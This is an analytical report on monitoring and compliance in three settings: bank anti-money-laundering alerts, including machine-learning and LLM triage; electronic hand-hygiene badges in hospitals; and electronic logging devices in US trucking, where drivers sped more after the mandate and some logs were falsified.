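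Under a policy that managers called a "flat cost paradigm," each department's budget was to stay level from year to year. The bank spent less on its American anti-money-laundering program in fiscal 2021 than in fiscal 2018, while its profits rose about 26%. The two executives in charge of the program listed staying within the flat budget as an achievement in their self-assessments. When the bank changed its monitoring scenarios at all, it almost always did so to reduce the number of alerts and the cost of reviewing them.

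TD Bank's executives also knew about the tests below the threshold. They discussed the Department of Justice's February 2018 settlement with another bank that had stopped such tests. Prosecutors don't name that bank in the TD papers, but the date and the facts match U.S. Bank. One of the two executives told an oversight committee that TD did "a lot of analysis" below each threshold. By then staff had effectively stopped this analysis, and from 2018 to 2022 they tested one of about 40 scenarios.

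TD Bank had a backlog of more than 70,000 alerts in 2018 despite narrowing its monitoring, according to FinCEN's order. The bank neither admitted nor denied the parts of the order that go beyond its guilty plea. In 2019, the global head of the program responded to the backlog by looking for ways to "scale back review or investigative rigor". The bank eventually cleared it with more staff, overtime and contractors, whose work some employees called shoddy. The additional completed reviews led to more requests to close customers' accounts, and until about the summer of 2019 a single employee reviewed those requests for retail accounts. From 2018 to 2021, customers whose accounts were awaiting closure received more than $5 billion into them.

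### Three problems called alert fatigue

People use "alert fatigue" for three problems: reviewers stop paying attention, the queue grows faster than staff can clear it, or managers try to save money by narrowing what the monitor flags. Better-designed alerts can help inattentive reviewers, but clearing a long queue takes more reviewers or fewer weak alerts. If managers are narrowing the monitor, someone whose budget they don't control must be able to see the settings and object.

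Both banks had long alert queues and narrowed their monitoring. Little in either case suggests that investigators had tired of alerts, and at U.S. Bank the people closest to the work wanted to review more of them. The clearest example of inattention comes from TD Bank and involved only one report a month, which is hardly overload. Throughout 2020, an executive received monthly reports that highlighted a money launderer's network as an outlier for its purchases of bank checks. She was the only recipient, but she did not read them carefully because she assumed that other executives were getting them too. According to FinCEN, her only comment was to ask for them quarterly.

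The better evidence on inattention to alerts comes from medicine, where software warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found that clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of prescription alerts. A doctor may read an alert and still have a good reason to override it, such as knowing that the patient has taken the two drugs together for years. Expert reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate, depending on the study. All five studies that examined harm linked inappropriate overrides to more injuries from drugs.

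One of the more detailed studies, *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, examined 496 overrides of drug-interaction warnings by the 62 primary care providers who overrode most often. About 68% of the overrides were appropriate, but the rest exposed patients to risks such as heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined why clinicians stop responding to alerts. The study followed 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at health centers in and around New York for three and a half years, during which the software issued about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted about a fifth of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

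Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept reminders for each additional reminder they received per visit, a drop that would take an acceptance rate of 20% down to 14%. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. A repeat was the same reminder to the same clinician about the same patient within a year, and about a quarter of reminders were repeats.

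The number of patients and visits made no measurable difference, so being busy was not itself the problem. Ancker and colleagues also found no general decline in responses as a reminder got older. They could follow only six new reminders, and the one with a clear early drop in responses was for flu shots, which many patients may have had elsewhere by late in the season. The study compared clinicians without changing their alerts, so differences between patients could explain part of the pattern. The researchers also did not check which overrides were mistakes.

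In *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, 55% of the physicians surveyed admitted dismissing alerts without reading them, although 76% found alerts helpful. The researchers then removed two types of alert, about 13,000 messages a month, and prescribing did not change significantly, so those alerts had probably been achieving little. The result doesn't show that doctors read the remaining alerts more carefully.

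These rates don't transfer directly to banks, because a bank analyst's job is to review alerts, while an alert interrupts a doctor who is trying to do something else. Hospital clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reported quickly dismissing alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart.

The finding about repeats is more likely to apply to banks, but acting on it can hide suspicious activity. Once an account at U.S. Bank had triggered an alert, the Queries could not trigger another for 90 days, however suspicious the new activity was and even if the first alert had led to a report. A 2013 review of only three Queries found that this rule had suppressed about 6,888 alerts worth investigating. A hospital can safely drop a second warning about the same two drugs if nothing about the patient has changed, but a second alert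 on a bank account may concern a different payment. An account that has already led to a report also deserves more attention than most.

### Machine learning that ranks or closes alerts

Machine learning is often proposed as a way to rank alerts so that analysts see the worst first, or to close the weak ones automatically. Better ranking alone would not have solved U.S. Bank's problem, because the Security Blanket already ranked transactions by how unusual they were, and the trouble came from where the bank cut off the list. Better ranking would have put more of the suspicious transactions among the top 500, but managers could still have chosen 500 because they had 30 investigators.

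Recent systems reduce false alarms. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a month of live use of a system that detects money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move money. The share of alerts that proved correct rose from 61% under the old rules to more than 89%. That saves the team of three analysts a lot of work, though one month is a short trial. These percentages also don't measure how many mules both systems missed.

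*Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) tested models on a synthetic dataset, so the researchers could know which transactions were laundering. Adding a second model cut the number of alerts from 72 to 65 and raised precision from 89% to 91%, but the number of correct alerts fell from 64 to 59. With live data, a bank would have seen fewer alerts and better precision without knowing that five of the seven lost alerts were correct, and might well have concluded that the system had improved.

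*Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025) describes a similar trade-off in a 2020 study at the Norwegian bank DNB, where a model cut manual reviews by 51% and detected 80% of suspicious cases. Whether that is acceptable depends on which cases the model missed and whether the bank uses the saved hours to look for them.

Language models can go further and read an alert in context. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), the model receives the alert, the related transactions and the bank's policies, and must classify the alert as harmless, worth watching or in need of investigation. This is much closer to an analyst's first review than scoring the alert is.

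The most informative test is of a related task, checking customers' names against sanctions lists. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (2026) gave alerts on synthetic customers to language models that a bank can run on its own computers. The models left far less work for second-stage reviewers than a fixed rule applying the same policy, and they usually gave correct reasons. They also let through about 2% of the listed people whom the rule had escalated, and different models failed for different reasons. A safety test that the researcher had specified in advance produced a pass only because of a data error, which the comparison with the fixed rule exposed. The study concludes that people should review the alerts a model clears, not the ones it escalates.

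If the model wrongly clears an alert, nobody will discover the mistake unless someone goes looking, whereas an analyst will discover a wrongly escalated alert in the ordinary course of work. Even so, many banks would find it more natural to focus their checks on escalated alerts, because only those arrive on somebody's desk.

Even perfect triage is limited to what the first filter passes on. *Extracting Money Laundering Transactions from Quasi-Temporal Graph Representation* (2026) proposes a model that works only on signals from an earlier system, such as a set of rules. At TD Bank, such a model would never have received a clearinghouse payment. The training data can have the same gap. If U.S. Bank had trained a model on data that labeled every unreported transaction as innocent, the model would have been trained to classify tens of thousands of wire customers as harmless, even though nobody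 had looked at them.

### Sampling what nobody reviewed

To know what share of violations it catches, a bank needs to estimate how many it misses. Missed violations can be in alerts that an analyst or a model closed, or in transactions that never triggered an alert. Precision doesn't count either kind of miss, so it can rise even when both increase.

Closed alerts are fairly easy to sample. Suppose software closes 100,000 alerts a month, and experienced investigators review 500 of them at random without knowing the software's verdict. If five deserved a report, the bank is probably missing about 1,000 a month. If none did, the result is reassuring but not proof of safety, because a sample of that size could still easily come up empty with several hundred missed reports among the 100,000. (The usual 95% upper limit is about 600.)

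Random sampling is a poor way to find suspicious transactions that never triggered an alert. If one in 100,000 is suspicious, only about one in 200 samples of 500 will contain one. Testing just below the alert threshold finds far more for the same effort, but it misses transaction types that the software doesn't screen. To check those, a bank can study cases discovered in other ways. TD Bank, for example, did not report one network that had moved nearly $120 million through its accounts until law enforcement alerted the bank. After a case like that, a bank can examine why its software had not led to an earlier report and search for other customers who behaved the same way.

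American policy is moving toward more automation and less paperwork. A rule that FinCEN proposed in 2026 would give banks credit for using AI effectively in monitoring, according to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance*. FinCEN had already told banks in October 2025 that they don't have to document decisions not to file a report. Court wants that guidance made binding, and argues that banks adopting new monitoring technology should not have to run the old system alongside it unless there is a clear risk-based reason.

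Running two systems indefinitely is expensive, and the old one is a poor benchmark if it missed most of the laundering. Running both for a few months would still show which alerts only the old system raises, and investigators could review a sample of those before the bank switches the old system off. Dropping the written explanations saves investigators time but makes closed alerts harder to review later. Dropping them would save little when software closes the alerts, because it can record its reasons with almost no extra time or money.

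## Electronic badges that record hand-washing in hospitals

Some hospitals use radio badges to check whether caregivers clean their hands when they enter and leave a patient's room. According to research cited in *Simple Actions, Complex Habits* (Steiny Wellsjo, 2021), about 1 in 25 American hospital patients has an infection acquired in care at any given time, and healthcare workers clean their hands less than half as often as they should.

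Hospitals have usually measured hand-washing by sending observers, but people tend to behave better when they are watched, which is known as the Hawthorne effect. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* describes a Brazilian intensive care unit where observers recorded 65% compliance in one phase of the study. Compliance was 40% when only an electronic counter was present.

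### What each signal shows

The nGage system, sold by Proventix, uses dispenser sensors and battery-powered radio badges worn by caregivers. Readers throughout the ward and at every dispenser pick up the badges' signals, according to RFID Journal's *Researchers Say RFID-Related Process Improvements Require Managerial Commitment* (2016). A badge signal from a patient's room shows that the wearer has gone in, which counts as an opportunity to wash. A dispenser signal shows that somebody took soap or sanitizer, and a badge close to the dispenser at that moment indicates who it was. The compliance rate is the number of dispenser events divided by the number of opportunities, according to ECRI's *Evaluation* (2018).

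None of these signals comes directly from the hands, and some systems rely on even less evidence. One that Hostettler et al. describe in *Sensor-Based Monitoring of Hand Hygiene in Hospitals* records a caregiver as having washed after standing at a dispenser for five seconds, though its designers concede that they can't be certain the caregiver did.

Badges also miss some of the five moments when the World Health Organization says caregivers should clean their hands, because those moments come up during care inside the room. A nurse who changes a wound dressing and then handles the same patient's drip should wash in between, but a system that tracks entry and exit does not record that moment.

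### The rise and decline across 71 units

*Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2017) studied how the badges affected caregivers' behavior over time. The researchers analyzed Proventix's data on more than 5,200 caregivers and about 20 million opportunities to wash, collected from 71 units in 42 hospitals between February 2010 and August 2013. Because the units switched on their badges at different times over three years, the researchers could separate the effect of the badges from general trends, such as a public hygiene campaign.

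The main measure was dispenser uses per bed per day. It averaged 28.4 shortly before the badges went live and 46 at launch, a rise of about 62%, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing*. Workers without badges didn't change their behavior. RFID Journal reports the result as a compliance rate, which rose from about 40% to about 55%. The 40% is presumably an estimate, since dispenser sensors alone can't count how often people enter rooms.

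The effect varied widely among the 71 units. Compliance rose in 55 of them, by 180% in the most successful one. Units where staff washed their hands more often before the badges were introduced also benefited more, so a hospital may not be able to rely on monitoring to fix its worst ward.

Dispenser use rose until about the 20th month and then declined. After three years it was back to its first-month level, still well above its level before the badges. The researchers calculated that the decline would take ten years to erase the gain. That estimate extrapolates from little more than a year of decline, and the third-year data come only from the units that adopted badges earliest.

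Novelty may explain part of the decline. Researchers in Toronto monitored the dispensers on a rehabilitation unit three times, six months apart. Dispenser use rose when monitoring began, fell as it continued, and recovered in the next monitoring period, according to Becker's ASC's *Can electronic monitoring systems improve hand hygiene*. But novelty alone would not explain why hand-washing kept rising for 20 months in the larger study.

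Managers may also have gradually stopped using the data. Proventix gave them compliance rates for each caregiver and left them to decide how to use the figures. Staats and colleagues had no information on what the managers did. Staff may also wrongly assume that nobody is looking. At a hospital in Manila, infection control nurses frequently reviewed camera footage of hand-washing, but several doctors and nurses believed that this rarely or never happened, according to *Infection control at an urban hospital in Manila, Philippines*.

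### When the badges came off

Twelve units at nine hospitals stopped using the badges during the study, typically after about a year, when the budget ran out. (In an earlier conference abstract, Staats and colleagues [2015] reported nine units.) Some of these units kept the dispenser sensors, so the researchers could still measure hand-washing, which fell below its pre-badge level.

It is less clear how far hand-washing fell below its original level after the badges came off. UCLA Anderson Review reports 35 dispenser uses per bed per day before the study and 28.4 after the badges came off, a fall of almost a fifth. But it also gives 28.4 as the starting average for the whole sample, so one of the two figures may be a mistake. RFID Journal reports compliance rates of about 46% before the badges, 55% with them and 44% afterward. That drop of two percentage points is much less alarming, and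 a modest change in staffing could cause it.

The researchers suspected crowding out, in which an outside pressure replaces a person's own reasons for doing something. Caregivers had washed their hands partly to protect patients. The badges also made them worry about the consequences of not washing, and over time this worry may have displaced the original motive, leaving them with neither once the badges were gone. Dai said in WashU's *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance* that the team based this prediction on past research and did not have the data to examine the underlying psychology.

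Paying people to wash their hands has produced a similar pattern. In a study by Gallani, hospital employees with a financial incentive improved quickly, but within two quarters after the incentive ended they had fallen back to their old level or, in some cases, below it. Physicians, who faced peer pressure instead, improved more slowly but kept their gains, according to Leadership Reverie (2023), a blog that summarizes the work. The comparison is suggestive, but physicians and other employees may differ in ways unrelated to the incentive.

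Other explanations fit the badge data about as well:

- **Management attention.** Staff may have taken the end of the program as a sign that managers no longer cared about hand-washing. The researchers raised this possibility too.
- **Workload.** A hospital that has run out of money for badges may also be short of nurses. In an earlier study by the same team, caregivers' compliance fell from 43% at the start of a 12-hour shift to 35% at the end, so a heavier workload could easily cost two percentage points.
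- **Staff turnover.** Newcomers lack the habits that regular staff have formed in particular rooms. Steiny Wellsjo, using data on 13,606 workers, found that compliance was 3 points lower when they covered a shift in another department. By that measure, outsiders would have had to cover about two-thirds of shifts to cause a two-point drop, so turnover is unlikely to be the main cause.
- **An unusually good start.** The units that stopped had begun at 46%, above the sample's average of 40%, and part of that lead may have been temporary. Staff might have washed more than usual while technicians were fitting the sensors. In a randomized trial, *Effect of Wearing a Novel Electronic Wearable Device on Hand Hygiene Compliance*, compliance fell from 73.5% in the first month to 56.6% in the last, and the researchers suspected that staff had simply got used to the auditors.

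Ecolab (2020), which sells a monitoring system, reported a possible counterexample from a trial of about three months in a 32-bed unit. Staff used the dispensers an average of 918 times a day before they received badges, 2,001 times with them and 1,340 times after giving them back. The seller chose the unit, the trial covered only that one, and three months may be too short for people to lose their own motivation. Still, the trial suggests that hand-washing doesn't always fall below its starting level when monitoring ends.

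There is fairly strong evidence that hand-washing falls after monitoring stops, but much weaker evidence that crowding out is the cause. A hospital group could test this by withdrawing badges from randomly chosen wards and having managers in half of those wards keep discussing the ward's dispenser figures with staff. If hand-washing fell below its level before the badges were introduced only in wards where managers stopped these discussions, the loss of managers' attention would explain the fall better than crowding out.

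### What a dispenser count misses

A caregiver who presses the dispenser lever and walks away produces the same signal as one who rubs both hands thoroughly. Staats and colleagues could not tell how much of the increase in recorded hand-washing came from caregivers pressing the lever just to satisfy the system. They also could not see whether caregivers neglected other tasks to make time for the extra washing.

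How often people wash their hands and how well they do it can change separately. The device in the randomized trial gave caregivers feedback on whether they had used enough sanitizer and rubbed it in for long enough. Caregivers improved on both but didn't wash more often. A hospital that counted only dispenser uses would have concluded that the device had no effect.

The badges can also misidentify who washed. *Obstacles to the successful introduction of an electronic hand hygiene monitoring system* (Levin, Razon and colleagues, 2019) cites a test in which nGage was 88.5% accurate in a simulation but only 50% accurate during real clinical work. These errors matter less for the main result in the 71 units, because a dispenser sensor counts every press regardless of who makes it. They weaken the finding that workers without badges didn't change their hand-washing, because when the system misses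 a badge, it counts the wearer as someone without one.

Levin and colleagues describe how inaccuracy reduced staff support for a different system, which a Jerusalem hospital introduced in a 13-bed intensive care unit in October 2013. Each staff member wore a bracelet that vibrated after a missed wash, and managers received monthly reports on everyone. The staff were enthusiastic at first, but about three months later, 31 of the 41 doctors and nurses who answered a questionnaire complained of false alerts or missed events.

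In 44 hours of observation, a trained observer counted 613 opportunities to wash, while the badge system recorded 372. The system's weekly compliance rates had almost no correlation with the observer's (0.03, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Staff said that if the hospital was going to score them, they had a right to accurate scores. The unit eventually removed the system.

The study of 71 units measured hand-washing but not infections, so whether the badges reduced infections is unknown. Steiny Wellsjo associates each additional percentage point of compliance with about 2% fewer infections. At that rate, the rise from 40% to 55% would mean roughly a quarter fewer infections. But an association from other hospitals can't establish that the badges had this effect, and the estimate would be too high if some of the extra dispenser uses were not proper washes.

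### Cameras that check technique

AI can fill some of these gaps by monitoring the hand-washing itself. *Artificial intelligence for monitoring hand hygiene compliance in healthcare settings* (Lin, Lv and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies, just over half of which used cameras. Some of the systems can time a wash and identify skipped steps, such as rubbing the fingertips. Better sensors might prevent a revolt like the one in Jerusalem, but not necessarily the decline across the 71 units, where caregivers really were using the dispensers less.

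These systems are still less accurate for people they weren't trained on. In one intensive care unit, models tailored to individual nurses were about 95% accurate at recognizing hand-washing movements, but general models were only 56% accurate, because nurses' hands and washing habits differ. A hospital would therefore need recordings of each new employee and agency nurse, or have to accept far more errors about them than about its regular staff.

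Lin and colleagues classify only one of the 45 studies as broader real-world use. At a burn center, a system with badges, dispenser sensors and cameras above the sinks monitored 41 workers, and compliance rose from 58.5% to 80.5%. The center also emailed everyone weekly feedback, ran training and rewarded staff who championed the program, so the increase can't be attributed to the technology alone. Physicians responded less consistently than nurses and wore their badges less over time.

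Another hospital put cameras over every sink in a surgical unit. The cameras pointed downward and recorded no identifying information. Staff got immediate feedback on a screen and a weekly report for each team. The quality of hand-washing improved by 193%, but it returned to its original level once the feedback ended. Since the system couldn't single anyone out, fear of individual punishment probably doesn't explain the relapse. Lin and colleagues mention the possibility that staff had relied on the system instead of remembering the steps themselves.

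Cameras can also check for protective equipment, although this work is at an earlier stage. One system does this while tracking contact between caregivers and patients, but it needs several depth cameras in each room and can't tell staff from visitors without extra identification. *TouchMap-OR* (2026) reconstructs which clinician's hands touched which surfaces in an operating room. Unlike dispenser counts, that could eventually help a hospital distinguish a missed wash that spread contamination from one that didn't.

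Lin and colleagues found too little evidence that AI monitoring prevents infections better than a well-run conventional program of training, reminders and feedback. They also warn of automation bias among infection control teams. If a dashboard shows 90% compliance, a team may stop visiting the ward, and nobody will notice that the camera over one sink has been misclassifying what people do.

### European rules on monitoring workers

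Data that can identify staff may fall under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Lin and colleagues recommend that hospitals consult staff before installing a system, limit who can see the data and how long they keep it, and specify whether they will use it only to improve care or also to punish people. Airlines have long taken a similar approach to flight data.

The EU's AI Act (2024) classifies AI systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behavior as high-risk. Before using such a system, employers must tell workers and their representatives, and they must assign competent people to oversee it. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

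Under the AI Act, a camera system that scores each nurse's hand-washing technique would probably count as high-risk. A badge system that only matches room entries with dispenser signals under a fixed rule may not count as AI, even though its errors can harm a nurse's reputation just as much. A hospital that follows only the Act could therefore give staff less protection from the older badge technology than from cameras.

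## Electronic logbooks in American trucks

The hospital badge study could not show whether caregivers neglected other tasks to make time for the extra hand-washing. Trucking has better data on such side effects. Since December 2017, most long-distance truck drivers in the United States have had to record their working hours on a device connected to the engine. The device does not monitor how safely they drive, but roadside inspectors record speeding and similar offenses, so researchers could measure changes in both compliance with the hours rules and unsafe driving.

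### Driving limits and paper logs

Congress has limited truckers' hours since 1935 because tired drivers are dangerous. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers* (2020), a driver may work up to 14 hours a day and drive for up to 11 of them, and must then take at least 10 hours off. Weekly limits also apply.

Limits on working hours are an indirect way to control fatigue, which nobody can measure at the roadside the way police measure alcohol. In June 2014 a truck driver hit a limousine bus in New Jersey and killed a passenger. He had driven 12 hours in his own car before his shift, and the limits don't count that time. By one estimate, up to 20% of truck and bus crashes involve a tired driver, but a National Academies panel concluded that there was too little information for a reliable figure.

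For decades drivers recorded their own hours in paper logbooks, and inspectors had little to check the entries against. Many drivers are paid by the mile, so they could earn more by leaving some of their driving hours out. Some also said that dispatchers gave them schedules they could not meet legally. According to *‘Data Driven’ Review*, the pressure to cheat came from customers too, and truckers, their employers and their customers have all worked around the rules since the 1930s.

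An electronic logging device records driving time directly from the engine, so a driver can no longer drive for 13 hours and write down 11. The regulator, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), also required devices to keep the original record when a driver or employer edits it. But when the engine is off, the device cannot detect whether the driver is asleep or loading crates, which counts as work. FMCSA (2015) therefore still makes companies keep supporting papers, such as dispatch records and expense receipts. It exempted from the device requirement trucks older than model year 2000 and drivers who need a log on no more than eight days in any 30.

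The regulator expected the mandate to prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year, a benefit it valued at $572 million a year. It expected costs of $1.8 billion, which the benefits exceeded only when it also counted about $2.4 billion in saved paperwork.

### Fewer hours violations, more unsafe driving

Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, tested the mandate's effects using data on four million roadside inspections and every federally recordable crash from January 2017 to September 2018. Many of the largest carriers had installed the devices years earlier, so the mandate changed little for them, and eight of these carriers served as the control group. Using a difference-in-differences design, the researchers measured how much small carriers changed after December 2017 and subtracted the change at those eight.

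Carriers with a single truck had 43% fewer violations of the hours rules after the mandate, according to the University of Arkansas, where Balthrop works. Their crashes did not fall, and they had 26% more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding, following too closely and changing lanes too often.

The three researchers described an earlier version of the work in MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, which gives the unadjusted figures. Before the mandate, inspectors found an intentional hours violation, including false and missing logs, in 10.6% of inspections of independent owner-operators. The share fell to 8.0% when the mandate began and to 6.0% after April 1, 2018, when penalties for driving without a device went up, and then leveled off. The researchers suspect that drivers can still benefit from breaking the rules because inspections are so infrequent.

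Owner-operators' unsafe-driving violations rose from 248 a week to 356, or about 43%, while those at large carriers rose 6.5%. Relative to large carriers, owner-operators' violations therefore rose by about 35%. The published estimate is lower, at 26%, probably because the researchers also adjusted for things like freight volumes, the number of carriers and the number of inspections.

This method assumes that, without the mandate, small carriers and the eight large ones would have changed at the same rate, which could be wrong. If demand for trucking was unusually strong in 2018, it might have drawn inexperienced drivers into business for themselves, and they may speed more than drivers at a big company with a training department. The adjustment for freight volumes accounts for the extra miles but not the inexperience. Because the control group has only eight companies, a new safety campaign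 at one or two of them could also shift the baseline.

The mandate may also have changed how inspectors work. FMCSA's *The Electronic Logging Devices Oversight Report to Congress* (2023) notes that electronic logs are quicker to check and free inspectors for other safety matters. If inspectors used that time to write up more unsafe driving, small carriers would collect more violations without driving any worse. Large carriers had switched years before, so comparing the two groups would not remove this effect. The effect is probably small, since an inspector generally has to see a truck speeding before stopping it, and it could hardly account for the whole 26%.

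### How certain is the crash result?

The evidence on crashes is weaker than the evidence on violations. In the unadjusted figures, owner-operators' weekly crashes rose 11.6% between matching periods of 2017 and 2018, while large carriers' crashes fell slightly, a change that could easily be chance. After adjustment, Scott and colleagues conclude only that small firms' crashes did not fall relative to large firms' and "may have increased". The university's press release, *Trucking Accidents Up After Electronic Logging Device Mandate, Study Finds*, goes further, reporting Balthrop as saying that the rise in unsafe driving likely caused more accidents.

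The benefit that the government had predicted would also have been hard to detect. Truck crashes killed 4,761 people in 2017, so 26 fewer deaths would be a reduction of about half a percent. A study with less than nine months of data after the mandate could easily miss a change that small. The result is better evidence against a large safety benefit than against the small one the government predicted.

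Heller and Sanner, two officials of the Truckload Carriers Association, a trade group, objected in *Compliance does not, and never will, equal safety* that the press had mistaken reducing crashes and speeding for the mandate's overarching goal. They have a point, because most of the benefits FMCSA counted were savings on paperwork. But the limits on hours exist for safety, and FMCSA did forecast fewer crashes. If the devices make drivers obey the limits and crashes don't fall, it is fair to ask what the added compliance achieved.

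Later national figures don't settle the matter. The share of inspections that found a driver over the limits fell from 1.19% in December 2017 to 0.52% in November 2018, according to FreightWaves' *Research reveals mixed ELD safety effects*. In its 2023 report to Congress, FMCSA compared the same starting figure with 0.77% in December 2021, which is still an improvement but suggests that some of the early gain had gone. (These rates are much lower than the 10.6% for owner-operators because they cover carriers of every size and leave out false and missing logs.)

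The share of drivers with speeding violations, by contrast, rose from 4.45% in 2018 to 5.07% in 2023, according to FreightWaves' *DOT*. However, the mandate was already in force in 2018, and the pandemic came between those years. FMCSA told Congress that new driving rules, pandemic exemptions and a new drug-testing database made it difficult to isolate the devices' effect on safety.

### Why better records of hours can lead to speeding

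An economic theory that Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published in 1991, in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, predicts this kind of result. They considered a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure well. One of their examples was a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. The teacher has good reason to drill pupils for the test and spend less time on curiosity or clear thinking, which the test doesn't measure.

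A simple version of the model has two tasks. Let *t*₁ be a driver's effort to obey the hours limits and *t*₂ the effort to drive carefully. The driver gains *a*₁ for each unit of the first and *a*₂ for each unit of the second, in the form of pay or avoided penalties, and bears a cost *C*(*t*₁, *t*₂). The driver then chooses the efforts that maximize

*a*₁*t*₁ + *a*₂*t*₂ − *C*(*t*₁, *t*₂).

At the best choice, the burden of a little more effort on each task equals the reward for it. If more effort on one task makes the other more burdensome, and the regulator raises *a*₁ but leaves *a*₂ alone, *t*₁ goes up and *t*₂ goes down. If the two tasks don't compete, raising *a*₁ doesn't lower *t*₂.

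In trucking, the tasks compete for time. A driver who averages 54 mph needs about 12 hours for a 650-mile trip, but the law allows only 11. With a paper log, the driver could leave out the extra hour. With an electronic log, the driver has to average 59 mph to finish in 11 hours, and has to make up for slow stretches wherever the road is clear. If the first two hours are in city traffic at 35 mph, the driver has to average about 64 mph over the remaining 580 miles, compared with 58 mph if the trip could take 12 hours.

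Delays at warehouses make this worse. A driver who waits four hours for a load has 10 of the 14 working hours left and would need to average 65 mph to finish the trip in time. At 54 mph, the driver would reach the limit about 110 miles short and lose the pay for those miles. The Congressional Research Service lists speeding to make up for lost time among the risks of such delays. It also reports that unpaid waiting costs each driver an estimated $1,300 to $1,500 a year. Drivers for large carriers wait less because they can often leave a trailer at the customer's dock and collect it when it is full.

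Scott told FreightWaves that the increase in speeding tickets among "the smaller guys" made sense because the mandate had made them less productive and they had to work faster. The study did not measure drivers' reasons, but its results fit this explanation. The increase was largest among owner-operators, who had reduced their hours violations the most and who lose income directly when they drive fewer miles.

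This exchange makes the roads more dangerous if an extra 5 mph is more harmful than an extra hour of driving. The University of Arkansas summary cites research that found a fairly limited link between fatigue and fatal truck crashes, and a much stronger one for unsafe driving. That would make the exchange a bad one. But fatigue leaves less evidence than speed. Crash investigators have no test for it and hesitate to put it in their reports, so the official record probably understates it.

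### False records

The shift from hours violations to speeding is offense displacement, and it requires no deceit. The driver who covers 650 miles in 11 hours has a truthful log, so an auditor could check every entry and find nothing wrong. Some carriers and device makers, however, have falsified logs.

Device makers had been able to certify their own products since February 2016, as Transport Topics' *FMCSA Toughens ELD Certification Process* explains. FMCSA put a device on its public list when the maker declared that it met the rules. Makers had a poor incentive because they sell to the carriers that the devices monitor, and a carrier that wants to break the limits will prefer a device that lets it. Under the old process, some makers could re-register devices that the agency had revoked. FreightWaves' *Inside DOT’s New ELD Approval Overhaul, What Changed and Why It Matters* describes an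 underground industry that openly offers to alter carriers' logs.

In December 2025 FMCSA began to vet devices before listing them. Staff now check the maker's contact details, the technical specifications and pictures of the device, and compare each application with devices the agency has revoked or is still considering. They can approve the application, deny it, review it further or ask for more information. Before the change, an agency official declined to give details of the checks, to avoid giving manufacturers "the playbook", according to Overdrive's *FMCSA official reveals bolstered vetting of ELD providers on the way*. Secrecy makes the checks harder to evade but also harder for outsiders to evaluate.

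*FMCSA to tighten ELD self-certification process* (Wiseman, 2025) reports that the agency, unlike Canada, still does not require an independent laboratory to test each device. A review of specifications and photographs may catch a revoked device under a new name. It is less likely to catch a device that works properly until a customer asks the maker to change a log.

FMCSA has also removed more devices. CDLLife's *Truckers back to paper logs as FMCSA removes 12 ELDs* (2026) reports that it revoked 79 between January 2025 and May 20, 2026 for failing to meet minimum standards. Such failures can result from bad engineering as well as fraud. On November 12, 2026, FMCSA took 133 devices off the list, the most it has ever removed at once. It revoked 121 of them, and the makers withdrew the other 12.

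*FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that the agency alleged some of these makers had erased driving time and invented rest periods for trucks that were on the road, and that some had sent inspectors false logs. Some logs showed trucks traveling at up to 130 mph because someone had shortened the driving time without changing the distance. At that speed, the 650-mile trip takes five hours. Comparing distance with time would expose such a log at once, much as AT&T's auditors checked whether the figures in their billing reports were consistent with each other. This check could miss a log in which the forger had changed both.

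Wilkens (2026), in *The Hidden Problem Behind FMCSA's ELD Revocations*, reports that dozens of registered devices may run on the same few software platforms. If one platform allows tampering, FMCSA could revoke one brand's registration while other brands with the same weakness stay on sale. The American Trucking Associations, which represents carriers, now wants independent certification to replace self-certification by manufacturers.

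Carriers caught tampering also seem to be less safe in general. The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, an organization of inspectors and regulators, studied roadside inspections from 2026 and two years of crash records. It found that carriers cited for tampering had higher crash rates and more violations serious enough to take a truck or driver off the road, according to FleetOwner's *CVSA study links ELD tampering to higher crash rates and OOS violations* (2026). The finding gives inspectors a good reason to look harder at those carriers, but it doesn't show that tampering causes crashes, because a company that falsifies logs may also neglect its brakes.

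False logs and displacement need different remedies. A tamper-proof device would end false logs but would not reduce speeding, and might increase it, because drivers could no longer hide a twelfth hour of driving. False logs could also change the interpretation of the 2021 study. If some devices were already open to manipulation in 2018, part of the 43% fall in hours violations may have been violations hidden from inspectors. Some drivers would then have been as tired as before, which would be another reason crashes didn't fall.

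### Would dashboard cameras close the gap?

An obvious response is to monitor the driving as well. Many carriers have installed cameras that use AI to detect speeding, tailgating, phone use or drooping eyelids, and that warn the driver or send a clip to a manager. In the model, the camera raises *a*₂, so drivers again benefit from driving carefully.

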